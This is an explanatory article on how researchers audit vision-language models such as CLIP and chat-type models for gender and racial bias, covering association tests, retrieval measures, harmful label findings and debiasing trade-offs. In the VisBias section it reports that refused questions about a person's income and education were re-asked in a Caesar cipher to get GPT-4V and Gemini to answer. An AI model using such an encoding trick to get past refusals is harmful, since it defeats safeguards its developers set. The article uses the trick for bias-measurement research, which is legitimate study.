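# Measuring social bias in vision-language models across word categories and sensitive attributes

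## What a bias audit of a vision-language model does

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes in images and text. Some score how well a picture matches a piece of text, and others write text about the picture. A bias audit tests whether such a model more readily associates certain words with people of one gender or race than with others, or more readily gives certain answers about them. The auditor gives the model pictures of people labeled by gender or race, collects its scores or answers, and compares them across groups.

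The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that separates the groups. Anti-discrimination law in many countries covers a long list of them, including age, religion, disability and national origin, but most AI research deals with gender and race, according to *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023). The auditor tests how the model links probe words, such as "nurse" or "terrorist", to the different groups. Probe words on one theme, such as occupation, religion or education, form a word category.

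Researchers define "bias" in different ways. Lee and colleagues define it as a disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually one that people consider unfair. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, leave fairness out of the definition and count any disproportionate association between a word and a demographic group. An audit can measure the disproportion, but somebody has to judge whether it is unfair.

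### Two kinds of model

A contrastive model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers, the embedding. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, so a photograph and a sentence become two points in one space, and the model can compare them directly. It does so by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

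cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the lists' geometric lengths. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. Models usually rescale every embedding to length 1 first, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes in its passage on CLIP that the sum of products is then already the cosine similarity. Suppose a caption has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and two pictures have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The first picture scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.6, so the first is the better match. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

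The best-known contrastive model is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. At each training step the model receives a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N possible pairings of a picture with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion pairings, nearly all false.

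During training, the model learns the word "nurse" from captioned pictures, without being given a definition. It can come to associate the word with anything in a picture that helps match it to captions containing "nurse", such as a uniform, a hospital ward or a woman's face. Such models are audited because they can learn associations in this way.

The method is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026) describes a contrastive model from Mistral that represents each picture or text as 1,024 numbers. Mistral trained it with the same kind of objective on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs, and it competes with models from Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba. A user can type a description to find the closest pictures, or give the model a picture and a list of class names and take the highest-scoring name. Developers also use these models to sort and clean the large picture collections used to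 train other systems.

A chat-type model answers questions about a picture in words. The model in Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the picture into embeddings, a small network that converts those embeddings into a form a language model can process, and a large language model that writes the answer. Its vision encoder started out as SigLIP 2, which Google trained by matching pictures with text. According to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), Google's Gemma models also use SigLIP 2 encoders. Many products therefore rely on contrastive training even though their users never see a match score.

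A contrastive model outputs a number for every pairing of face and word, including pairings that make no sense, and the auditor can rank and average those numbers. A chat-type model outputs sentences, which someone must sort and count. It may also refuse to judge the person in the picture, which leaves the auditor with nothing to compare.

### Where the models are in use, and what harm they can do

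Vo's (2026) introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* lists accessibility, information search, robotics and medicine among the applications. Searching for people is the use most directly relevant to bias. In *Needle in a case*, Faber, Żurek and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model as tools for investigators searching the pictures on a suspect's phone. They ran 33 queries, including "a man in a gray hoodie and jeans", over more than 80,000 images. CLIP ranked the images by cosine similarity to the query. The other system, built on Google's PaliGemma 2, captioned every image and then ran an ordinary text search on the captions. Commercial forensic products have also begun to offer searches in everyday language, but Faber and colleagues note that the vendors do not disclose technical details of their models, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

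Similar searches run on street cameras. NVIDIA's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds* (2026) explains how operators can use embeddings from vision-language models to search a city's cameras in plain language. Flock, a company with some 120,000 cameras and licence plate readers across the United States, gives police officers a free-text search box for video, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* (September 2026). Chemello (2026), in *Surprise, Surprise*, reported that officers can use it to find people as well as vehicles by appearance. It is unclear what type of model Flock uses to match searches to video. Police forces also use AI to analyse body camera recordings. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reported that the models missed basic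 details, such as whether an officer drew a gun, in one in four cases. This figure does not show whether the errors fall evenly on different groups.

Writers on fairness distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative (or "allocational") harm is the unfair distribution of jobs, money or services. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists housing, employment, social services, finance, education and healthcare as the areas where it occurs. Representational harm is the portrayal of a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or the failure to recognise that the group exists. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, cite systems that tagged photographs of female doctors with "nurse", and others that mistook female snowboarders for men. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act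 Theory*, also count flattering and neutral generalisations as stereotyping, since these too present a group's members as all alike and different from everyone else.

Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as "often upstream" of allocative ones, but also harmful in themselves. In a hypothetical example from Hamidieh and colleagues, airport security uses a model to judge passengers' moods from their faces. If the model links "anxious" more strongly to one group, that group might face more searches. Katzman and colleagues thought computer vision systems were less prone to allocative harm because organisations did not typically use them to hand out opportunities or resources. However, they were considering photo-tagging software, which is further from a decision about a person than a police search of street-camera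 footage is.

No audit score is itself a measure of harm. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing ways of measuring fairness in image tagging into five families and found that each could be used to measure any of the four types of representational harm they had identified. Readers therefore cannot tell from the method alone which harm the auditor had in mind, and the auditor has to state it.

### A small audit worked through

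Suppose an auditor has photographs of six faces, three labelled female and three labelled male. The auditor puts the caption "a photo of a nurse" through a contrastive model's text encoder and the photographs through its image encoder, then computes the cosine similarity between the caption and each face. The numbers below are invented.

| Rank | Face | Label | Match with "a photo of a nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
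| 1 | A | female | 0.29 |
| 2 | B | female | 0.27 |
| 3 | C | male | 0.26 |
| 4 | D | female | 0.24 |
| 5 | E | male | 0.22 |
| 6 | F | male | 0.20 |

The auditor now counts the women and men in the two best matches, and both are women. Since half of the six faces are labeled "female", an even result would have been one woman and one man, so the auditor reports that the model links "nurse" to women. Taking the k best matches and counting the groups among them is called top-k retrieval, here with k = 2. Six faces are too few to show that the model has this bias, because a random shuffle would put two women on top one time in five. A serious audit needs far more faces but follows the same steps. In those steps, the auditor has made five choices that could have been different.

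Auditors first choose the words. "A photo of a doctor" would have produced a different ranking, and "a photo of a person who works as a nurse" might have too. Auditors can also learn little about occupations in general from one word, so they write lists. Hamidieh and colleagues used 374 words.

Other details in an image can also affect its score. If the top-scoring image shows a woman in a blue tunic, the score may be due to the tunic rather than her gender. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* to audits that use everyday photographs, in which kitchen utensils, for instance, tend to appear with women. An auditor can reduce the problem by using close-ups of faces, such as those in FairFace, or counterfactual images, versions of one picture that differ only in the person's apparent gender or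 race.

Group labels matter just as much. Someone labeled face B female, probably by looking at it. If they had written "male" instead, the top two would be one woman and one man, and the count would no longer show a bias, even though the model's scores were the same.

The fourth choice is the score. With k = 2, both retrieved faces are women. With k = 4, three of the four are, and with k = 6 the split is even because the auditor retrieves all the faces. The auditor could instead compare the mean match for women, 0.267, with that for men, 0.227, which gives a gap of 0.04. This association score uses all six faces, while the count uses only those above the cut-off, and on real data the two can differ on how strong a link is.

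Finally, the auditor chooses a baseline, the result to treat as free of bias. Two women out of two is as lopsided as a result can be if the baseline is an even split, but it is about what one would expect if the baseline is a workforce in which nine nurses in ten are women.

Auditing a model that answers in words involves the same choices. Hirota and colleagues formalize the general procedure. The auditor has a set of images, each with a group label, and a set of prompts. For each prompt q and group a, the auditor collects the model's outputs into a set O(a, q). The auditor then computes a bias score S(q) ≥ 0 for each prompt from the differences between the groups' sets, and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. The prompts take the place of the caption, and a score of zero is the baseline.

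### Three approaches

Audits of vision-language models follow three main approaches, which differ in what they take as evidence of bias. The first is the word association test, as in the nurse example. The auditor matches single words against faces and records which groups rank highest for each word, as Hamidieh and colleagues did in their So-B-IT audit of four CLIP-type models. The second approach compares a model's answers about photographs that are as alike as possible apart from the person's apparent gender or race. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) matched photographs more loosely in *VisBias*. They collected ten for every combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations, 700 in all, and asked chat-type models about each person's income, education, political leaning and religion. The third approach tests whether the user's own appearance affects the model's answers to unrelated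 requests. Hirota and colleagues attach a photo of a face with a note such as "I've attached my photo", so that the model treats it as the user's, and then request something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person or an explanation of linear algebra. If the heroes of the stories are more often mechanics for male users and nurses for female ones, the user's apparent gender has affected a task to which it was irrelevant.

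## The case for testing which faces a model links to which words

A photograph cropped to the face shows a person's rough age, expression, skin and hair, but not whether the person is an attorney, a Buddhist or a college graduate. If a contrastive model still matches "attorney" more closely with white faces than with others, nothing in the photographs justifies the difference, so the model must have learned the link in training. Hamidieh and colleagues built their So-B-IT audit on this argument. Audits of everyday photographs cannot rely on it, because clothes and backgrounds can be evidence of a person's job or religion.

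The method also takes little compute. A computer embeds each face only once, and each additional word then requires one text embedding and one cosine similarity per face. The whole benchmark in *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), which uses about 10,000 portraits from FairFace and a second set of photographs, runs in under half an hour on one graphics processor. An auditor can therefore test hundreds of words, including ones that nobody suspected would show a bias.

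The argument holds better for some words than for others. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall et al., 2022) left out pairs such as "happy" and "sad" because a smile is a good reason to match a face to "happy". So-B-IT includes "happy", "angry", "old" and "young", all of which a face can show. Even for "attorney", a crop may include a collar, a headscarf or glasses, which could affect the match. If a model learned in training to link headscarves to a word, the audit will record that as a link to gender or race.

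### The Word Embedding Association Test

The method comes from psychology. The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998, measures how quickly people pair a demographic group with pleasant or unpleasant words. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted it to embeddings as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times.

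The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for men and words for women. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

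Suppose "office" and "salary" score 0.05 and 0.03, so that both lie slightly closer to the words for men, while "home" and "wedding" score −0.04 and −0.02. The means are 0.04 and −0.03, the standard deviation is about 0.036, and d is about 1.9, where the maximum for two sets of equal size is 2. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the tester repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two new sets and counts how often the gap is larger.

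Later researchers extended the test to sentences and then to images. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) combined the two by testing ViLBERT and VisualBERT, which process a picture and a text jointly, so that the embedding of "lawyer" changes with the picture beside it. They needed pictures of men and women in every role the tests mention. Two standard collections of captioned photographs had too few for most tests, so most of their 10,228 images came from Google Images.

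Averaged over all the pictures, the link between gender and occupation had an effect size of 0.91 to 1.12 in VisualBERT and 1.55 to 1.82 in ViLBERT. The results for race were less consistent. One version of a test linking African American and European American names to competence gave 1.50 in one model and −1.21 in the other. Ross and colleagues then restricted the comparison to pictures that contradict the stereotype, so that the word "woman" was paired only with pictures of women lawyers and women teachers. The bias mostly remained, and they concluded that it came largely from the language side of the models.

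A tester can use a contrastive model to compare words with photographs. Berg and colleagues applied WEAT to CLIP this way, using pictures of men and of women as the attribute sets A and B. The effect size had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace, two collections of face photographs, and small changes in caption wording could also reverse it. They judged WEAT unsuitable for such models and turned to measures from research on search engines, which count who appears among the top results and proved steadier.

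### Crime and non-human labels

In *Evaluating CLIP*, OpenAI's own researchers (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) ran an early test of CLIP on faces. They gave the model 10,000 FairFace images and a list of 21 labels, and recorded the label that matched each face best. Fourteen labels covered every combination of FairFace's seven racial groups and two genders. Three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

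CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female faces. It gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all faces and about 14% of Black faces. Berg and colleagues later repeated the test with a different version of CLIP. The table gives both sets of results as percentages of each group.

| FairFace group | Crime label, Agarwal and colleagues | Crime label, Berg and colleagues | Non-human label, Agarwal and colleagues | Non-human label, Berg and colleagues |
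|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 0.2 |
| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

White faces received the most crime labels in both runs, contrary to the expected stereotype. The test design may explain this, because a face is labeled "criminal" only if that label matches it better than every other label, including the one that names the person's own race and gender. Hamidieh and colleagues say that CLIP matched the label "white" to white people less readily than it matched other racial labels to the people they describe. This weaker match could lead to more "criminal" labels for white faces even without any special link between crime and white faces.

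Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the list of labels matters. CLIP gave crime or non-human labels to 29.5% of faces aged 10 to 19. When they added the label "child" without changing the model, the figure fell to 14.7%, while the figure for people in their thirties barely moved. They concluded that whoever writes the list of labels partly determines which biases appear.

The two runs also gave very different results. The rate of crime labels for Indian faces was 24.4% in one and 2.7% in the other, which also had almost no non-human labels for Black faces. Berg and colleagues used a smaller image encoder and had to guess at the captions because the original description lacked detail, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

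A later test, in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024), used better information about the people because they had stated their own age and gender. The face crops came from videos of 5,567 participants in seven countries.

Hazirbas and colleagues gave the models the 1,000 object names of ImageNet, a standard image collection, plus "people" and "face". They counted a prediction as harmful if most of the five best matches were primates, pigs or cockroaches. On average, the models made harmful predictions for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2, a newer model than CLIP, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%.

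Whether women or men received more harmful labels depended on the model. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. These rates are so high partly because the list has eighteen kinds of primate and very few names that fit a human face. The gap by skin tone is harder to dismiss because it appeared in every model. Hazirbas and colleagues also found that a face mask sharply reduced harmful labels, so what a person wears in a cropped photograph can strongly affect the results.

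### How So-B-IT scores a word

So-B-IT scores each word separately, so labels do not compete. Hamidieh and colleagues collected its 374 words from earlier lists and from suggestions by GPT-3.5, then sorted them into ten categories. The auditor first turns each word into a caption. The adjective "lazy" becomes "a photo of a lazy person", the noun "nurse" becomes "a photo of a nurse", and an activity follows "a photo of a person who is". The model embeds the caption and every face in FairFace's training split, whose race and gender labels came from crowd workers. The auditor then computes the cosine similarity d(c, x) between the caption c and each face x.

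From these similarities come two separate measures. One is an association score called C-ASC, which compares a group G with everyone else in the dataset D:

C-ASC(c, G) = (mean of d(c, x) over G − mean of d(c, x) over the rest of D) / (standard deviation of d(c, x) over D)

In the earlier example with six faces, the women's faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.267 with "a photo of a nurse", and the men's faces averaged 0.227. The difference is 0.04 and the standard deviation of the six scores is about 0.030, so the C-ASC of "nurse" for women is 0.04 / 0.030, or about 1.3. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because cosine similarities in these models often differ only slightly from face to face, so whether a gap of 0.04 is large depends on the spread.

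C-ASC is based on the WEAT effect size but uses one set of words instead of two, so it can score "terrorist" without needing an opposite. However, if a model matches one group's faces more closely with almost any caption about a person, WEAT cancels this shift by subtracting one set of words from the other, while C-ASC does not. So-B-IT's results show signs of such a shift. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the political word closest to Black faces was "populist", with a score of −0.07, so every political word on the list matched Black faces less well than it matched the rest. Hamidieh and colleagues also report that OpenCLIP retrieved few Black or Latino people for almost any word about behaviour. They treat this as a harm in its own right, because image search could fail to show these groups at all.

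The other measure uses top-k retrieval with k = 100. It is the normalized entropy of the groups' shares, p₁ to pₙ, among the retrieved faces:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

Here n is the number of groups, and a group with no faces contributes zero. With two genders, a 50–50 split gives 1, a 75–25 split gives 0.81, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and 100 faces of one gender give 0. Random draws from a balanced dataset would seldom be more lopsided than 60–40, which still scores 0.97. A 90–10 split has the same entropy whether most of the faces are women or men, so the auditor has to look at the faces or the C-ASC scores to learn the direction of the skew. A model's score for a category is the average entropy of the words in that category, though an average can hide a few very skewed words.

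Retrieval always returns 100 faces, even for a caption that describes none of them, so Hamidieh and colleagues also measured how well a caption fits faces in general. They computed the average similarity between the caption and its top matches, then compared it with the same average for each of the 10,000 most common English words. A result of 75% means the caption fits faces better than three quarters of those words do.

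### What the audit found in four models

Hamidieh and colleagues tested OpenAI's original CLIP and three related models. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. FaceCLIP was trained on pictures of faces from an earlier LAION collection. DebiasCLIP is a version of CLIP that Berg and colleagues altered to reduce gender bias.

Gender bias was strongest in the occupation category, by a wide margin. This is partly unavoidable because the list includes words like "actress", "waitress" and "policeman", for which a model that understands English should retrieve mostly one gender. However, these are only a few of well over a hundred occupations. Racial bias was strongest in religion, politics and education. Of the four models, OpenCLIP had the least racial bias and the most gender bias, while DebiasCLIP had the reverse.

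The C-ASC scores show which words contributed to these averages. The table gives the word closest to each of five racial groups in OpenCLIP, with its score.

| Group | Crime and justice | Politics | Religion | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | psychopath, 0.32 | globalist, 0.76 | jewish, 0.59 | attorney, 0.87 |
| Black | felon, 0.37 | populist, −0.07 | primitive, 0.13 | porter, 0.48 |
| Latino | gang-related, 0.20 | socialist, 0.36 | jewish, 0.16 | counselor, 0.25 |
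| Middle Eastern | terrorist, 1.05 | terrorist, 1.11 | jewish, 1.08 | historian, 0.44 |
| East Asian | abnormal, 0.40 | authoritarian, 0.31 | buddhist, 0.80 | pianist, 0.50 |

The scores vary widely, which a list of top words alone would not show. "Gang-related" is the crime word closest to Latino faces, but its score is only 0.20, meaning that the average Latino face matches it a fifth of a standard deviation better than other faces do. "Terrorist" scores 1.05 for Middle Eastern faces. If individual faces' scores follow a bell curve, the average Middle Eastern face matches that word better than more than 80% of other faces do. "Terrorist" appears with two slightly different scores, perhaps because it was tested with two caption templates.

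Among the behaviour words, "ambitious" was closest to men (0.53) and "bossy" was closest to women (0.60). Among the crime words, "terrorist" scored 0.75 for men, and none scored above 0.02 for women.

Counting race and gender together revealed biases that counting either alone would not show. More than half of the 100 faces that OpenCLIP retrieved for "homemaker" were Indian women. FairFace has fourteen combinations of race and gender in roughly equal numbers, so an even split would have included about seven. Counting gender alone would have shown that the model links homemaking to women, but not that most of those women were Indian. "Farmer" retrieved mainly Indian men, "CEO" mainly white men, and "terrorist" mostly Middle Eastern men.

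Findings like the link between "homemaker" and Indian women are the best arguments for the approach. Nobody had reported that link before, and an auditor with a short list of suspected stereotypes would probably not have looked for it. But such findings depend on the photographs as well as the model. Berg and colleagues measured the gender bias of a single version of CLIP at 0.233 on FairFace and only 0.034 on UTKFace. So-B-IT used FairFace alone, and Hamidieh and colleagues list tests on other collections as future work.

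### Did removing gender bias increase racial bias?

Hamidieh and colleagues concluded from DebiasCLIP's results that debiasing a model for one attribute can make it more biased on another. In the original CLIP, "ambitious" and "rich" were most strongly associated with East Asian faces. In DebiasCLIP, the association of these words with white faces had grown substantially, and Middle Eastern men were even more strongly associated with "terrorist". They compare this to Whac-A-Mole because a model that can no longer rely on one shortcut relies more on the others.

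DebiasCLIP places two learned tokens, which act as extra words with no readable meaning, in front of each caption. During training, a small second network predicts the gender of each face from its match scores alone. Training adjusts the tokens until those predictions are poor, while a further objective keeps the model good at matching pictures with texts. Training used gender labels but no race labels, so a side effect on race is plausible.

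However, the two models in this comparison use different image encoders. The original CLIP in So-B-IT used ViT-B/32, which cuts a picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while DebiasCLIP was built on ViT-B/16, which uses patches of 16 by 16. Berg and colleagues measured gender bias of 0.185 in the undebiased ViT-B/32 model and 0.233 in the undebiased ViT-B/16 model. So-B-IT did not include an undebiased ViT-B/16 model trained on the same data, which is needed to separate the effect of debiasing from that of the encoder.

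Berg and colleagues made that comparison and found that gender debiasing also reduced racial bias. They used MaxSkew, which takes the most over-represented group among the top 1,000 faces and calculates the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its fair share. Gender debiasing cut MaxSkew by 69% for gender, from 0.233 to 0.073, and by 40% for race, from 0.549 to about 0.33. If a fair share is one face in seven, the most over-represented race went from about 25% of the top results to about 20%. A second ranking measure showed a 45% reduction for race.

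Both findings can be true. Berg and colleagues tested adjectives of character and status such as "honest", "lazy" and "criminal", including the ten they had used to train the tokens. So-B-IT also covers religions, political labels and many occupations, which the tokens were not trained on. Berg and colleagues trained on faces from FairFace's training split and tested on faces from its validation split, whereas So-B-IT tested on the training split. DebiasCLIP's gender bias may therefore be lower in So-B-IT than it would be on new faces.

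Al Sahili and colleagues provide further evidence by comparing four matched versions of OpenCLIP before and after applying the same technique, under the name Prompt Array. They used FairFace and PATA, a set of photographs of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. They measured skew, the relative gap between two groups' labeling rates. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. The table shows the skew for crime labels before and after debiasing.

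| Photographs | OpenCLIP encoder and training pairs | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | B/32, 400 million | 0.45 → 0.71 | 1.64 → 1.51 |
| FairFace | L/14, 400 million | 2.18 → 2.23 | 2.76 → 2.14 |
| FairFace | B/32, 2 billion | 1.07 → 1.12 | 1.30 → 1.51 |
| FairFace | L/14, 2 billion | 2.65 → 1.96 | 4.02 → 6.64 |
| PATA | B/32, 400 million | 1.86 → 1.78 | 0.69 → 0.93 |
| PATA | L/14, 400 million | 3.10 → 2.28 | 2.18 → 2.21 |
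| PATA | B/32, 2 billion | 1.98 → 1.12 | 1.34 → 1.66 |
| PATA | L/14, 2 billion | 1.24 → 1.07 | 4.64 → 5.33 |

Race skew rose in all five cases where gender skew fell. Hamidieh and colleagues described the same pattern, but here the encoder was held constant. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of the changes are tiny and crime labels are rare. The larger unaltered models gave crime labels to only about 3% of FairFace portraits, so a few faces can change the ratio a lot. Al Sahili and colleagues also do not say whether they trained the tokens against gender, race or both. When adjectives for warmth and coldness replaced the crime labels, race skew changed less, rising in some cases and falling in others.

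Another technique, Bias Prompts, removes the directions associated with gender and race from the text embeddings. On FairFace, it cut the smaller CLIP model's gender skew from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised its race skew from 1.81 to 2.95. In the larger CLIP model, it raised gender skew from 0.23 to 1.09 and cut race skew from 5.28 to 0.98. On PATA, both skews fell in the smaller model and rose in the larger one.

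Debiasing a model for one attribute can shift bias to another, but it does not always do so, and So-B-IT's comparison cannot show that this happened in DebiasCLIP. Hamidieh and colleagues drew from the comparison the advice to check every attribute after debiasing for one, which is sound whether or not that happened.

### Later audits and newer models

Al Sahili and colleagues also offer a partial check on So-B-IT's finding that OpenCLIP has more gender bias and less racial bias than CLIP. In So-B-IT, OpenCLIP had a much larger encoder and about five times as much training data, and either could have caused the difference. Al Sahili and colleagues compared the two families with equal encoders and 400 million training pairs each. For crime labels, OpenCLIP had higher gender skew in three of four comparisons and lower race skew in three of four. With the larger encoder on FairFace, for example,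 gender skew was 0.23 in CLIP and 2.18 in OpenCLIP, while race skew was 5.28 in CLIP and 2.76 in OpenCLIP. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which says LAION data improves gender fairness.

The same two models show why a measure of skew should be reported with the share of people who receive the label. CLIP gave crime labels to 13% of the portraits and OpenCLIP to only 3%, though OpenCLIP distributed them more unevenly between men and women. So-B-IT's retrieval measure cannot detect this difference in frequency because it always retrieves 100 faces.

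Other researchers have extended association tests to many more models. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, applied tests derived from WEAT to 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured links between pleasantness and race, gender or age, with flowers and insects as a comparison that involves no people. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* covers 43 CLIP models and is directly relevant to the argument from cropped faces. It reports that the models reproduce human first impressions of faces, and that impressions of things a face cannot show, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset.

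The basic technique remains standard. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes cosine similarity between image and text embeddings as the predominant way to measure social bias in CLIP. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) evaluates a new debiasing method using MaxSkew on FairFace and UTKFace, and adds a third dataset, FACET, to test whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar photographs.

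In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested four multilingual models in ten languages, again on FairFace and PATA. The four included SigLIP 2, the Google model whose encoder many chat-type models use. The results went against the idea that learning from many languages reduces bias.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models, including fifteen SigLIP 2 models, in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They asked each model whether celebrities were blond, which a photograph does show, rather than using stereotyped words. They then recorded each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst, typically blond men. A model that uses gender as a shortcut for hair colour will fail on this group. Larger models did better overall, but in comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger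 one did worse in 16 of 26 cases. The amount and quality of training data predicted performance better than model size did.

These three studies, by Ghate, Al Sahili and Sarridis and their colleagues, tested newer models or more of them, but none used So-B-IT's 374 words. So-B-IT's ranking of categories therefore still rests on four models from 2022 or earlier. In that ranking, occupation is worst for gender, while religion, politics and education are worst for race.

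## The case for comparing a model's answers about matched photographs

The second approach tests models on their answers and decisions about people. A chat model's answer can affect someone immediately, for example when it recommends a salary for an applicant or labels a female doctor as a nurse, whereas a match score for a face and the word "attorney" has no effect until someone uses it to rank or sort pictures. Because clothes and backgrounds can also affect an answer, the auditor needs pictures that differ only in race or gender.

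This design works even for questions that have no correct answer. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) had models rate people in pictures as job candidates, which nobody could do accurately from a picture. If the pictures differ only in race and gender, an unbiased model should rate every group alike, so the auditor does not need to know what an accurate rating would be.

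### From probe words to answers

In So-B-IT, "lawyer" and "Buddhist" are probe words, and the auditor looks for the faces that match them best. With matched photographs, the auditor starts with a picture and looks at the model's answer. The picture usually shows the person's occupation, for example by showing them in scrubs or in a kitchen. The auditor asks about income, education and religion in questions with a fixed list of answers.

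For VisBias, for example, Huang and colleagues chose seven occupations with a lopsided gender or racial make-up in the United States: basketball player, nurse, firefighter, CEO, cook, doctor and lawyer. They searched Google Images and kept pictures whose descriptions named the person's race, gender and occupation. For each of the 700 pictures, the model had to choose one of six income brackets, from under $20,000 to over $100,000, and one of four levels of education, from secondary school to a doctorate. It also had to choose one of four political leanings and one of four religions (Islam, Christianity, Hinduism or Buddhism), without the option of "none".

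GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 refused nearly all of these questions, and Huang and colleagues counted the refusals as unbiased. They then asked the questions again in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter three places along the alphabet. GPT-4o still refused, but the other two answered. Gemini and the open model LLaVA assigned higher incomes to men than to women, and Gemini and GPT-4V assigned men more education. LLaVA chose a person's religion based on their apparent ethnicity, while GPT-4V chose Christianity for people of every ethnicity.

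A second test used 70 random pairs of people with the same occupation. Huang and colleagues asked the model whether person A was more educated than person B and then, with the pictures in reverse order, whether A was less educated than B. A model that ranks one person above the other answers "yes" once and "no" once, and they treated this as a sign of bias. For income, Gemini's rate of such answers rose from 7.1% in plain English to 30.0% in the cipher. However, the rate does not show which group the model ranked higher. The model may have ranked two CEOs by their clothes, and mistakes in reading the cipher could explain some of the rise.

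Huang and colleagues also had the models describe each picture 16 times, then looked for words that were unusually common for one group. Some fit familiar stereotypes, such as "nurse" for women. Many others simply name things in the photographs: "laptop", "desk" and "dessert" for Asian people, "pasta" and "seafood" for white people. Gemini's lists include "embiid" and "nowitzki", the surnames of two basketball stars. If a model recognises a star or reads the name on a shirt, its answer about income may reflect what it has learned about that player. (A fourth task, in which models complete a form of 20 personal details, involves no photographs of people.)

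### Clothing, background and objects

The laptops and the pasta are examples of visual confounding. A feature of the picture confounds an audit if it varies with race or gender and also affects the model's answer.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured how common this is in four collections of everyday photographs that researchers use to test for gender bias. They reduced each picture to one kind of information and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A list of the objects in the picture gave 71% to 81% accuracy, depending on the collection. The background, with the person blacked out, gave 58% to 66%, and an 8-by-8 grid of coloured squares gave 56% to 68%.

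The researchers then altered the pictures slightly and repeated the bias tests. For chat-type models, the bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women, on questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?". Slightly blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166% on one collection, and blacking out a tenth of the objects changed Qwen2-VL's score by 41% on another. These are percentages of the original score, so even a 166% change may be modest in absolute terms, such as a rise from 2 to about 5.3 percentage points. Changes in brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, usually moved the scores by less than 10%. This suggests that the other changes affected the scores by removing content from the picture, not just by making it look odd.

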